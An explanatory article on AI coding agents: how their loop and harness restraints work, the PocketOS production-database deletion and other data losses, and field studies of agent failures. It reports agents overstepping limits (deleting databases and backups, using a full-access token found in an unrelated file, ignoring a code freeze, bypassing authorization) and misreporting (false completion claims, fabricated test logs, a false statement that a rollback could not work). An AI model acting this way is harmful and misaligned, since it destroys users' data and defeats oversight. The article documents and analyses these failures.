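# How AI coding agents fail, and the designs proposed in their place

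## What a coding agent is and what normally restrains it

An AI coding agent is a large language model that calls tools in a loop to change and run software until it judges a task done. The user describes the task in ordinary language, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature. The model reads the files that seem relevant, edits them and runs commands, using the result of each step to choose the next. Widely used products include Claude Code from Anthropic, Codex from OpenAI, Cursor and GitHub Copilot. In *What is agentic engineering?*, the programmer Simon Willison defines agents in general: "Agents run tools in a loop to achieve a goal". Willison considers the ability to execute code decisive for coding agents, because a model that can run its own code can detect that the code fails and try again.

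A program's source files make up its codebase. Programmers keep the codebase under version control, usually with Git, which stores successive states of the files so that anyone on the team can compare them or return to an earlier one. Each stored state is a commit, and Git can reliably restore only what somebody committed. Tests are small programs that run parts of the code and check the results against the expected ones. To change a shared codebase, a programmer usually opens a pull request, which is a proposed change that someone reviews before merging it. The production environment is the live system that customers use. A test environment, which many teams call staging, is a copy of that system for trying changes.

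Coding agents came into practical use in the first half of 2025, and by the middle of 2026 most professional programmers worked with them, though surveys disagree on how many did so every day. The highest figures come from JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey of more than 15,000 professional developers by a company that sells programming tools. It found that between May and July 2026, 90% used agents at work at least weekly and 68% daily. In JetBrains' *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026), developers in the same survey estimated that agents wrote 47% of their code entirely, on average. That estimate is rough, because respondents picked from broad bands and the averages for agent-written, AI-assisted and handwritten code add up to 112%. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) reports daily use of only 37% in April 2026, up from 14% in 2025. Its sample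 includes executives and students, but the figure for developers alone was 40%, so the mix of respondents does not explain the gap with JetBrains' 68%.

Traces in code give evidence of agent use that depends less on anyone's memory. *Agentic Much* (2026) searched 128,018 projects on GitHub, the largest site for hosting code, for marks that agents leave, such as co-author credits on commits. It estimated that 22% to 29% of the projects had adopted agents by February 2026. EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) reports that GitHub counted 110 million pull requests in September that began with an agent's draft. These made up more than 40% of all pull requests, up from 17% in March. The count does not show how many were merged.

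### One small task, step by step

*Agent loop*, a page in Anthropic's developer documentation, describes one session from start to finish. The user asks the agent, "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts" (auth.ts is a source file).

A coding agent consists of two programs, a model and a harness. The model can only turn text into text. The harness is an ordinary program that provides the tools, carries out the model's tool calls and applies any restrictions. It first assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a description of each tool, the conversation so far and the user's request.

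The model's first output is a tool call, a structured request to the harness. Here the request is to run `npm test`, which runs the project's tests. The harness runs it, and three tests fail. It adds the test output to the conversation and sends the full conversation back to the model. The model then requests the contents of auth.ts and its test file, auth.test.ts, and the harness returns both. Next, the model requests an edit to auth.ts and another run of `npm test`. All three tests pass. The next output contains no tool call, only a sentence for the user: "Fixed the auth bug, all three tests pass now." An output without a tool call ends the run, so the harness shows the user the sentence. The full record of the run, with every output, tool call and result, is called its trajectory.

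*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the same cycle for OpenAI's Codex. The loop repeats until the model produces a message for the user instead of a tool call. The message may be a report or a question. Bolin adds that the main output is often the code the agent has written or changed on the user's machine, rather than the message.

So the model decides when the work is finished. According to Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, an ordinary session stops when Claude, the model, "judges it has completed the task or needs additional context". Nothing in this basic loop checks the model's closing sentence against the files. In the example, that sentence was true and followed a passing test run. If the model had skipped the second run and written the same sentence right after the edit, the loop would have ended the same way. A false completion report is a statement that work is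 done or tested when it is not, whether or not the falsehood is intentional.

Users can limit the loop. Claude Code accepts a maximum number of turns (a turn is one output of the model together with any tool calls in it) and a maximum spend. A limit of two turns would have stopped the example before the edit. A run can slightly exceed its spending limit, because the harness can't determine what a response cost until it arrives. Without a limit, the loop runs until the model stops calling tools, which can take a long time on a request like "improve this codebase".

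### What the model can see

The model has no memory from one call to the next, so each call has to include the whole conversation again, plus the latest tool call and its result. If every step adds about the same amount of text, *n* steps send 1 + 2 + … + *n* portions, or roughly *n*²/2. Bolin concedes that the data Codex sends grows quadratically, but explains that each new prompt begins with the whole of the old one, so the servers can reuse their earlier computation. When they do, the work of running the model grows only in proportion to *n*.

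A harder limit is the size of the context, the text the model receives at each step. Every model has a maximum, its context window, and standing instructions, tool descriptions, file contents and command output all count towards it. An agent can make hundreds of tool calls on a single request. As the conversation nears the maximum, the harness compacts it by replacing older messages with a summary. The summary may omit something important, such as a user's early instruction to leave the settings folder alone. Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early in a session may be lost, and advises users to put lasting rules in CLAUDE.md, a file the harness supplies with every request.

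A model can stop following an instruction even when it is still in the context. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026), which describes the design of the open-source agent OpenDev, lists this "instruction fade-out" among the problems of long sessions. To counter this, OpenDev's harness inserts short reminders just before the model chooses an action.

### From suggesting to executing

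Earlier AI tools for programmers only produced text. Code completion proposes the next few lines in the editor, and the programmer accepts or ignores them. In a chat, the programmer asks a question and copies whatever looks useful from the answer. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a study of how people use Codex, contrasts these uses with delegation, in which the user hands over a multi-step task and the tool inspects files, runs commands and makes changes on the user's behalf.

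A fixed pipeline can also have several steps, but a programmer has set their order in advance. One model call might identify the faulty file, another might write a fix, and an ordinary script might then run the tests. The model produces the content of its steps but can't add any. In an agent, the model also chooses the order, so the auth.ts session could have gone quite differently if the first test run had revealed a missing file.

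A bad suggestion in a chat window has no effect until a person copies it out, and that person has a chance to read it first. An agent's command takes effect when the harness runs it. The result goes first to the model, and the user may look at it later or read only the closing message. By then, dozens of further steps may depend on the mistake. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the agent can run any command that the user could run from the terminal. A pull request at the end still lets a reviewer check the agent's code before it enters the shared codebase, but it doesn't restore files the agent deleted along the way.

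### Policies, filters and sandboxes

Harnesses therefore restrict what tool calls can do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) sorts the existing restraints into three kinds and compares them across six harnesses. ("YOLO mode" is slang for letting an agent run unchecked.) The restraint that applies depends on the tool. Each built-in tool does one fixed job, such as reading, writing or searching files, and its code is part of the harness. The shell tool runs any command a person could type into a terminal.

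Policies on built-in tools set which files those tools may access. Since the harness performs the operation, it can check the file's location in each call and allow the call, refuse it, or show an approval prompt, which the user must answer before the call goes ahead. One common policy lets the agent read anything in the project folder but requires approval before it writes there. These policies don't apply to the shell tool, which can also read and write files.

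Filters restrain the agent's shell commands. The harness compares the text of a command with a list of patterns, and the matching rule allows the command, blocks it or triggers an approval prompt. For example, a user could allow `ls`, which lists files, and deny `git`. The filter checks only the wording, so a different command with the same effect as a blocked one may get through.

A sandbox limits which files, programs and networks a command can reach, however the command is worded. It doesn't protect the files inside it. Legitimate work often needs something outside the sandbox, so most harnesses either leave it off until the user turns it on or, when a command fails inside it, ask the user whether to run the command again without it.

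Zhong and colleagues found these defaults:

| Harness | Built-in tools, inside the project | Built-in tools, outside the project | Default rules for shell commands | Sandbox for shell commands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | asks before writing | asks | about 150 | off until the user turns it on |
| Codex CLI | allows | asks before reading, refuses writing | 120 | on, with fallback |
| OpenCode | allows | asks | 10 | none |
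| Gemini CLI | asks before writing | refuses | 75 | off until the user turns it on |
| Cursor | allows | allows | none | on, with fallback |
| VS Code Copilot | asks before writing | refuses | 122 | off until the user turns it on |

When an agent uses a built-in tool to change a file in the user's home folder but outside the project, Cursor allows the change, Claude Code and OpenCode ask the user, and the other three harnesses block it. For shell commands, OpenCode has ten rules and no sandbox, while Cursor has no rules but turns on a sandbox. The number of rules is a poor measure of strictness, because a rule can either allow or block a command. Users can also adjust some harnesses more than others. Codex CLI and VS Code Copilot did not let users write their own policy for the built-in tools, and Cursor's filter accepted only rules that allow a command.

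Defaults also change, and the table no longer describes how Claude Code starts. It is the most widely used of the six, with 39% of the developers in the JetBrains survey using it at work. From version 2.1.283, interactive sessions in the terminal and in the VS Code editor start in Auto mode. A classifier, a program that sorts actions into risky and acceptable, reviews most actions in the background and blocks the risky ones without asking anyone. The older arrangement, which asks for approval before file edits and shell commands, is still available as Manual mode, but people tire of the prompts and approve them without reading them.

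A harness can also withhold a tool altogether. In OpenDev's planning mode, as Bui describes it, the harness offers the model only read-only tools, so the model cannot call one that writes. One of OpenDev's five layers of protection is a set of written instructions to the model, which help only as far as the model follows them.

Coding agents also act on systems beyond the user's machine, where fewer restraints apply. Bolin notes that the Codex sandbox covers only the harness's own shell tool. Tools that users attach through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to outside services, have to enforce their own limits. Claude Code takes a snapshot of each file before editing it so that a user can undo a bad edit, but Anthropic states that snapshots cannot cover actions on databases, deployments and other remote systems. For those, Anthropic refers users to the permission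 settings, which have to stop an unwanted command before it runs.

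## The PocketOS deletion and other destroyed data

On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software handles reservations, payments and vehicle records for car rental businesses. The database was on servers run by the hosting company Railway, so undoing file edits on the programmer's own machine could not restore it.

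PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described the deletion on X the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. A few days later, Railway employee Mahmoud Abdelwahab gave the company's version in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Crane and Abdelwahab agree on which command the agent ran and that nobody had asked it to delete anything. Crane is the only source for what the agent was doing beforehand.

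### From a login problem to a deleted database

According to Crane, the agent was doing a routine task in the test environment when a login credential did not match what a service expected. The agent tried to fix this by deleting a volume, the kind of virtual disk where Railway's customers keep their databases.

To delete one, the agent needed an API token, a secret string that a program sends with its requests to a service in place of a password. The agent searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also authorised every other operation in the account. Crane says he did not know this.

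The agent then used `curl`, a standard program for sending web requests, to send Railway's server the token, the identifier of a volume and the name of an operation, `volumeDelete`. The server accepted the token and deleted the volume and its backups. The volume turned out to hold the production database. Crane says the deletion took nine seconds, and the newest backup he could still access was three months old.

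The next morning, people arrived to collect rental cars, and the businesses had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping to reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. The restored database was missing customers who had signed up in the previous three months, although the payment system was still billing them.

### How long the data were missing

Crane wrote his post more than 30 hours after the deletion, when he still didn't know whether Railway could recover the data. By then PocketOS had loaded the three-month-old backup and its customers were working again, with large gaps in their records. Much of the reporting takes the 30 hours from his post as the length of the outage, including OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a public incident monitor. Neither Crane nor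 Abdelwahab says how long the full outage lasted.

The date of the deletion, Friday 24 April, is more certain. Crane, who posted on Saturday 25 April, placed it on "one Friday afternoon", and AI Incident Database's *Cursor* page also gives 24 April. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, a report for ABC News (Leib, 2026), is off by a day in calling Sunday "the day after the initial incident".

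Leib reports that Crane announced the recovery on that Sunday, 26 April. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) dates the announcement 27 April. A post from a Sunday evening in the United States would be dated Monday in Europe, so both dates may well be right. Either way, the last three months of data were missing for about two days.

Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, told ABC News that his team restored the data 30 minutes after connecting with Crane, and Crane confirmed that timing. Cooper must have heard of the problem before those 30 minutes began, because Crane's Saturday post already quotes a public reply from him: "Oh my. That 1000% shouldn't be possible."

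The source of the recovered data is less clear. Abdelwahab writes that Railway keeps "disaster backups" for every customer at another site, in case hardware fails or a data centre is lost. He also writes that the agent's request had made PocketOS's ordinary backups "look unavailable" in the dashboard, the website where customers manage their services. That wording suggests that at least some of the ordinary backups survived, but he doesn't say which copy Railway used. Railway says PocketOS got back all of its data, and Crane's announcement is consistent with that.

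Eleven days earlier, another customer had lost production data through the same operation, apparently for good. *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, describes how the customer deleted the wrong volume on 13 April while trying to resolve a conflict between two volumes. The customer asked whether Railway had any copy of the data. An employee answered that `volumeDelete` "performs an immediate, permanent deletion without a grace period", and the thread ends there. If Railway was already keeping disaster backups for everyone, either this employee didn't know about them or the company did not normally use them to repair a customer's mistake. Crane's post had passed 6.8 million views within days, and that attention very likely contributed to the different outcome.

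### Five conditions

For PocketOS to lose its data in this way, five things had to be true at once.

1. The agent chose to delete a volume when it could have asked the user or looked for a harmless fix.
2. Cursor's harness carried out the command.
3. A token with full access was in a file the agent could read.
4. Railway's API deleted the volume immediately, with no confirmation and no way to undo it.
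5. The backups that PocketOS relied on disappeared together with the volume, and it had no recent copy anywhere else.

The second is the least documented. Cursor advertises guardrails that can stop commands from destroying production environments. It also has a plan mode, which, like OpenDev's, is supposed to be read-only until the user approves a plan. On Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, a commenter quoted a later post in which Crane wrote that Cursor had been in plan mode at the time. If so, Cursor failed to enforce its own restriction. But Crane's long account doesn't mention this, and another commenter thought he must be exaggerating. *I can't believe this bug is back again*, a thread on Cursor's forum about the same model switching from plan mode to full agent mode and damaging files, offers some indirect support. Cursor replied that it was already tracking this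 class of bug. That makes Crane's claim plausible, but the thread is not about PocketOS.

Crane and Railway disagree about whether Railway's tokens can be limited. Crane writes that they cannot, and that "every token is effectively root". Abdelwahab lists two narrower kinds, one that covers a single workspace and another that covers a single project and can be confined to one environment. He concedes that the page for creating tokens did not make the choice obvious and that the easiest path produced the broadest token. So Crane was wrong to say that no limits existed. But the limits Abdelwahab describes restrict where a token works, and PocketOS needed a limit on which operations the token could perform. A token created to manage domains in the production environment, and confined to that environment, might still have been able to delete the production volume.

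Railway has since changed the fourth condition. On 1 May, it announced in *Undoable volume deletes, standard SSH, auto-deploy toggle* (2026) that a volume deleted through the API can now be recovered for 48 hours. Deletions through the dashboard already worked that way. Abdelwahab adds that the company now also delays deleting the backups, though the *Backups* page of Railway's documentation still states: "Wiping a volume deletes all backups."

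### Who blamed whom

Crane blamed both Cursor and Railway, but Railway more. He had paid for the most capable model available and written safety rules into the project's configuration, as the vendors advised. He complained that Cursor's protection consisted of text, and wrote that "System prompts are advisory, not enforcing." (A system prompt is the set of standing instructions that a harness sends to the model.) He wanted the services that agents call to enforce safety through tokens limited to particular operations, backups stored away from the original, and confirmations that an agent cannot complete by itself, such as a text message to a person. He put off the question of whether Anthropic was responsible for the model's behavior. In remarks to PC Gamer, he compared the case to an accident in which the protections turn out not to exist, and asked whether that is the victim's fault.

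Cooper attributed the deletion to a "rogue customer AI" that someone had given a token with full permissions, and that then called an old part of the API that lacked the delay. Abdelwahab is more generous to the customer. He admits the faults in the API and the token page, and argues that an agent works from its interpretation of a task, and that interpretation can drift. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic when it reported the recovery.

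Most commenters on Hacker News blamed Crane. He had left a powerful token within the agent's reach without checking what it could do. He had not read the documentation on backups and kept no recent copy with a second provider, which many of them considered a basic duty. Several were shocked that a long account of the disaster contained no admission of any mistake by PocketOS. Others replied that no single request should be able to delete a database and its backups, whoever sends it.

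They also argued about whether a confirmation step would have helped. An API has no screen where someone must type "DELETE", and if the server had replied "Are you sure?", the agent could have sent a second request to confirm. One commenter had built APIs in which the first request returns a list of everything that would be deleted, plus a one-time code for the real deletion. A careful agent might then notice the word "production", but a careless one could still use the code. Crane's proposal, which requires a human to confirm through a separate channel, would prevent that but make deletions impossible to automate. With a delay, scripts can still delete volumes, and a mistake can be reversed whatever the agent does next, provided that someone notices within 48 hours.

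The critics have a strong case on the token and the missing outside copy, both of which PocketOS controlled. Their case is weaker when they treat the rest as a normal consequence of using agents. Railway claims in its notice that "A human hesitates before a bad command", but eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another customer using the same API deleted the wrong volume and lost production data, by its own account without an agent. The API was therefore already a hazard for people. In the PocketOS case, the agent decided on a deletion that nobody wanted and went looking for a way to carry it out.

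### Four other losses

Jason Lemkin, a technology entrepreneur, was trying out Replit, a service whose agent builds and hosts an app from the user's description. Fortune (2025) reports that in July 2025 the agent deleted a live company database during a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software. Lemkin had told it not to proceed without human approval, so the deletion was a constraint violation, an action that breaks an explicit user instruction. The agent seems to have treated empty results from the database as a fault it had to repair, though that detail comes from its own later explanation. The software did not enforce the freeze, which existed only as an instruction, and the agent kept its write access to the live data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded by announcing an automatic separation between development and production databases.

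At DataTalks.Club, a site with free data engineering courses, the agent misjudged which systems a file described. The site's founder, Alexey Grigorev, made the resulting data loss public in March 2026 and took most of the blame. He was using Claude Code with Terraform, a program that creates and removes cloud servers and databases according to a written description and records what it has created in a state file. Grigorev had moved to a new computer without that file, so Terraform began to create duplicates of everything, and he asked the agent to remove them. When he then supplied the old state file, which listed the real site's systems, the agent ran Terraform's command to destroy everything in it. This deleted the site's database and its automatic snapshots. Amazon, the hosting provider, found a surviving snapshot and restored the data about a day later. Grigorev then turned on deletion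 protection, a setting that makes Amazon's databases refuse deletion requests until someone switches it off.

In the September 2026 case, Claude Code allegedly deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds on a developer's own Windows machine, according to TechRadar's *'Do not let programs run commands on your machine'*. That is too fast for anyone watching the screen to save much. The deletion went through junctions, which are entries in the Windows file system that look like ordinary folders but lead to a folder somewhere else. A program that follows junctions while deleting a folder's contents also empties the folders they lead to. The agent had misjudged which files its command would delete. A sandbox that resolves each junction and refuses writes outside the project folder would have protected any files beyond it, but Claude Code's sandbox is off by default. The word "allegedly" is TechRadar's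 own, and there is no second party, as there was with Railway, to confirm what the command did.

The evidence is weakest for the television series. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent with access to the server that held a finished season. In October 2026 the agent reportedly deleted the edit and months of work, and the show could not air. The agent evidently treated the finished material as something it was free to remove, but the reason is unknown. Nobody was supervising the agent, even though it could delete the finished version, and the production must have lacked a usable second copy, or the show would have aired.

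The press reports incidents like these because they are dramatic, so the reports don't show how common such losses are. The field studies in the next section address that question. In these incidents, the outcome depended heavily on backups. PocketOS, Lemkin and Grigorev each recovered their data from a copy that the agent had not reached.

### What an agent's confession is worth

Crane's post is famous in large part for the agent's reply when he asked why it had deleted the volume. The agent began by quoting a rule against guessing, which included an expletive, and added, "and that's exactly what I did." It then listed other failings, including running a destructive action without being asked and not reading Railway's documentation, and wrote, "I violated every principle I was given". Crane presents this as "the agent on the record, in writing". *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports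 that the agent in the September case also apologised.

When Crane asked his question, the model had only the text of the conversation to go on, and it generated a likely continuation. That text contained a set of rules, a disastrous command and an angry user demanding to know the reason, so a contrite list of broken rules was very likely to follow, whatever had produced the command. Gizmodo's *Claude-Powered Agent Apparently Deletes Company Database, Debases Itself Further in Confession* argues that nobody who had just watched a chatbot take part in a major mistake should expect it to assign blame accurately. Futurism warns that Crane's whole account relies heavily on the agent's diagnosis of itself.

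Some commenters on Hacker News thought this too dismissive. They pointed out that current models write out intermediate reasoning before they act, and that a later answer can draw on that text if the harness keeps it in the context. In that case, the earlier reasoning is better evidence than the later answer, and a person can read it directly. Another commenter cited the neuroscientist Roger Sperry's experiments on patients whose brain hemispheres had been surgically disconnected. The patients fluently explained actions whose real cause the speaking half of the brain could not have known. This shows that people invent reasons too, which is a good argument for distrusting human explanations but doesn't make an agent's more reliable.

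In its confession, the PocketOS agent overstated its guilt on a point that anyone can check. The only rule about destructive actions that it quoted forbids "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user requests them. Deleting a volume at a hosting provider is not a Git command, so the agent didn't break that rule as written, though it did something worse than the rule forbids, as it remarked itself. Crane repeats the overstatement when he writes that the agent "admits to violating every one" of its safety rules.

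The reply also misled some of Crane's critics, who took it as proof that PocketOS had carelessly used one volume for both testing and production, and counted this among Crane's errors. The agent wrote only that it had failed to check "if the volume ID was shared across environments". That is equally consistent with PocketOS having two separate volumes and the agent picking the wrong ID. Abdelwahab calls the deleted volume "a production volume" but doesn't say whether it was also used for testing.

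In the Replit case, the agent wrongly told Lemkin that rolling the database back to an earlier state would not work. He could have lost his data if he had believed it, but he tried the rollback anyway and recovered everything. The agent also explained that it had "panicked", a claim nobody can test.

A confession may still suggest possible causes to test. A commenter on Hacker News suggested running the model in a simulated environment until it does something destructive, changing whatever it names as the cause, and counting whether destructive actions become rarer. For a single incident, the record of the agent's steps is better evidence than its confession. Crane's post quotes the final command and the reply, but not the steps between the credential mismatch and the deletion. Those steps would show whether the agent looked up which environment the volume belonged to.

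## What field studies of coding agents count as failure

In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed 20,574 sessions between developers and coding agents and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done. They classified only 11 of these as causing damage that was hard to reverse. In *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) confirmed 547 safety failures among user complaints about AI coding tools and rated 326 of them, nearly 60%, as high or critical in severity.

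Constraint violations were the most common failure in both studies, at 38% and 40%. Their findings on harm differ, mostly because one study sampled sessions and the other sampled complaints.

### How the 16,118 episodes were found

Earlier research on agent failures relied mostly on benchmark trajectories, which come from tasks set in advance with no developer present. Tang and colleagues studied sessions from real work instead. SpecStory saves chats with coding agents as text files in the project folder, and some developers publish those files on GitHub with their code. Those files provided 14,789 sessions from September 2024 to April 2026. Another 5,785, from January to April 2026, came from SWE-chat, a public collection of command-line sessions whose developers had agreed to share their logs. Together the sessions cover 1,639 repositories, each a project's codebase with its version history.

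The researchers call a failure "misalignment" and count one only when the agent didn't do what the developer asked or misjudged what the developer meant, and the developer corrected it or objected in the chat. They don't count mistakes that the developer fixed without comment or that nobody noticed.

A language model, GPT-5.4, read each session as a whole, because an objection in the eighth message may refer to an instruction in the third. It wrote a short record of every breakdown, with quotations from the chat. Many of the 29,896 records were wrong. Some flagged behaviour that the developer had accepted without complaint. Others reported skipped work that the agent may have done, since many logs leave out tool calls and file changes. The team therefore had GPT-5.4 check each record against the quotations in it, and 46% of the records were rejected.

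Two experts read 200 of the surviving records and judged 93% of them genuine. Annotators also checked 30 sessions for missed episodes and rated the extraction's completeness 1.77 out of 2 on average. So 16,118 is a fairly good count of the objections in these logs.

The labels on the episodes are less reliable. GPT-5.4 labeled each episode with a form, a cause, a degree of damage and a resolution, and the team compared 100 of these assignments with labels two researchers had agreed on. Its labels matched theirs in 84% of cases for the form of the failure but only 64% for the degree of damage. Before discussing the damage labels, the two researchers had agreed on just 71% of them.

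### Seven forms

About 30% of episodes have more than one form, so the shares add up to more than 100%. The last two columns separate agents that work inside a code editor, such as Cursor and GitHub Copilot, from those that run on the command line, mostly Claude Code.

| Form | What the agent does | All | Editor | Command line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint violation | breaks an instruction the developer stated | 38.33% | 32.26% | 49.49% |
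| Misread intent | acts on a wrong interpretation of the request | 26.95% | 28.39% | 24.31% |
| Inaccurate self-reporting | gives a wrong account of its own work | 22.58% | 20.36% | 26.66% |
| Faulty implementation | attempts the right task but writes incorrect code | 17.82% | 22.89% | 8.49% |
| Wrong diagnosis | misjudges the code or the source of a problem | 11.56% | 12.78% | 9.30% |
| Overreach | does more than the developer asked | 10.20% | 11.50% | 7.80% |
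| Execution error | issues a command that can't work as written | 2.87% | 2.09% | 4.32% |

Many constraint violations are small. One developer wanted a minimal database change to let a single column hold empty values, and the agent turned it into a full migration procedure. Other agents kept asking for confirmation after developers had told them to stop.

Tang and colleagues' worked example of this form is much more serious. A developer wanted users to be able to log in without passwords. The agent changed the Terraform description of the Amazon-hosted user accounts in a way that replaced the whole set of accounts and destroyed existing users' data. A later change would have deleted the accounts again. The example is strange, though, because the labelling rules require an instruction that the developer stated literally, and the researchers write in their summary that this constraint "should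 have been inferred" once the data loss was visible.

Misread intent often starts with a vague request. A developer asked, "could we paginate?", and the agent built infinite scroll, which loads more items as the user scrolls down. When the developer asked how to get to the next page, the agent answered that there was no need to.

Most inaccurate self-reports are false claims that a task is complete. In one session, the developer asked the agent to re-verify a task item by item and confirm that the feature worked. The agent reported that all 10 items were in place, but the developer got an error as soon as they tried the feature, because the database lacked a column the code needed. In 28% of these episodes, the agent also violated a constraint, for instance by reporting that it had met a condition when the required file was missing.

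The examples of the other four forms are more ordinary:

- **Faulty implementation:** A developer asked for more tests, and the agent wrote one that expected the year 1961 where the function returned 1936.
- **Wrong diagnosis:** A build failed with errors in named source files. The agent told the developer that those files didn't exist in the project and blamed old settings at the hosting service. The next build failed on the same files.
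- **Overreach:** A developer asked why one slide was in landscape format. The agent took this as a complaint and changed the format of the presentation, which the developer wanted in landscape throughout.
- **Execution error:** The agent joined two commands with `&&`, which the developer's version of PowerShell, a Windows command line, did not accept.

The study's account of causes explains little. It attributes 74% of constraint violations to "instruction-following failure", which the labelling rules define as not following a clear instruction for no identifiable reason, so the label only restates the violation. For 27% of all episodes, GPT-5.4 could not determine a cause. Loss of earlier context, which can happen when a harness compacts a long session, accounts for only 4%. This suggests that most of the broken instructions were still in context, but a chat log rarely shows what the harness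 removed before the model's next step.

A fault in the harness can also look like a fault in the model. In an engineering post of April 2026, Anthropic described a bug in Claude Code that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning from the context. The agent kept working with less and less record of why it had chosen its actions, and users complained of forgetfulness and odd tool choices. The bug had passed several human and automated code reviews as well as unit tests. A developer who objected in the chat during those weeks could not tell whether the model or the harness was at fault.

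### Damage and repair

In 90.50% of the episodes, the agent only wasted the developer's effort or reduced their trust. This class includes both a single wasted message and an afternoon lost to a wrong diagnosis, as long as the error never reached the code. In another 8.44%, the agent damaged the code or another system in a way that was easy to reverse, such as by making an edit that broke the build.

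Eleven episodes (0.07%) involved damage that was hard to reverse. In one, the agent rewrote a project's Git history and deleted uncommitted work. In another, it finalised a release without confirmation. Five of the 11 affected something outside the project, such as a live deployment or a remote service.

The count of 11 is uncertain because it depends on the label that GPT-5.4 assigned least accurately. If 1% of the effort-only episodes belonged in the most serious class, that class would contain more than 150 episodes. When the researchers repeated the analysis on 500 sessions with Claude Opus 4.8, the share of hard-to-reverse damage stayed below 2%. This supports the conclusion that such damage is uncommon in these logs, but the true share could still be many times larger than 0.07%.

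Only 9.33% of episodes include a repair visible in the chat. In the rest, the session ends or moves on without a clear sign that the problem was gone. The agent made 91.49% of the 1,504 visible repairs after the developer objected and 2.99% unprompted. The developer took over in the other 5.52%. Tang and colleagues conclude that safety currently depends on developers continuing to watch the agent.

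That conclusion may be right, but the 91.49% is weak evidence for it. The study counts an episode only if the developer objected, so we should expect most repairs to follow an objection. It leaves out cases where an agent runs the tests, finds its own mistake and fixes it before anyone comments, so it can't show how often agents correct themselves.

Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) offer better evidence in *SWE-chat*. In a later, larger release of their collection, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns, while developers interrupted it or objected after about half of their prompts. They also report that developers usually found errors only by inspecting the output.

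Their figures also depend heavily on the definition of failure. Baumann and colleagues count any correction, rejection or failure report as pushback, and find it after roughly 46% of prompts. Tang and colleagues use a stricter method and find about 5 episodes per 100 developer messages in command-line sessions, some of which come from an earlier release of the same collection. Frequent pushback is also compatible with a good result. A language model rated the SWE-chat sessions for success from 0 to 100 and gave 87.5% of them at least 50.

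### Editors, command lines and the trend

Developers objected to agents in editors about 13 times per 100 messages, and to command-line agents about 5 times. Constraint violations made up a third of the objections in editors and half of those on the command line. Multiplying each share by its overall rate gives roughly 4.3 constraint violations per 100 messages in editors and 2.5 on the command line. Tang and colleagues describe command-line sessions as "more prone" to these violations, but that is true only of their share of objections. The share is higher on the command line because other failures, especially faulty code, are much rarer there. Part of the difference in rates may arise because command-line developers delegate larger tasks and watch less closely.

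Damage reached further on the command line than in editors. Of the command-line episodes that damaged something, 8% affected external systems and another 31% affected the wider project, such as its Git history. The figures for editors were 2% and 13%. The two groups used different products for different tasks, so the interface may not be the reason for the difference.

Between February 2025 and April 2026, the fitted trend in episodes fell by about 12 per 100 developer messages, a large improvement. Constraint violations and inaccurate self-reporting made up a growing share of the remaining episodes, while the shares of faulty code, wrong diagnoses and overreach shrank. Tang and colleagues suggest that training rewards code that passes its tests because tests are easy to run automatically, while obedience to a user's particular wishes and honest reporting are harder to measure. This explanation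 is plausible, but they did not test it.

Some of the improvement may come from the mix of sessions, because command-line sessions, which have a lower rate, are concentrated in the later months. The researchers checked the changes in shares separately for editors and the command line, but report no such check for the overall rate. The evidence for a growing share is considerably stronger for constraint violations, whose share rose significantly in both settings, than for inaccurate self-reporting, where the rise was not significant in either.

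Constraint violations can become less frequent even as their share of failures grows. If the overall failure rate halves while their share rises from 30% to 45%, developers see a quarter fewer violations per message. The rising share still matters for designing safeguards, since better coding ability alone seems to remove other failures faster than it removes constraint violations.

Episodes also cluster within projects. After a session with at least one episode, the next session in the same repository also had one 52% of the time, compared with 34% after a session with none. At these rates, about four in ten sessions would contain an episode. The clustering probably occurs partly because problems go unresolved and partly because some developers are quicker to object.

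### 547 failures from public complaints

A GitHub issue is a public report that a user files with a program's developers, usually to describe a bug or request a feature. Al Hasan and Biswas collected 16,586 issues from the repositories of 13 AI coding tools and models, including Claude Code. They looked for failures of "operational safety", by which they mean unintended harm during ordinary use, with no attacker involved.

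Three language models voted on each issue, which left 789 candidates. The first author and two annotators read these and confirmed 547. They excluded setup errors, feature requests presented as safety concerns, and bugs without operational impact. To build their categories, they also drew on 185 research papers about the safety of AI-generated code.

The most common categories were constraint violations (221 incidents), destructive operations (134), authorization bypasses (100), forgotten context (89) and deception (86). An authorization bypass gets around an access control, for example by running a command that edits files outside the permitted folder. "Deception" means an unsupported claim that work was done, whether or not the agent intended to deceive. In 53 incidents the agent fabricated evidence, such as a test log, and in 50 it presented unverified work as sound. An incident can fall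 into several categories. Only two of the papers covered any of the three most common categories, because earlier research had focused on the code that models write and paid little attention to what agents do.

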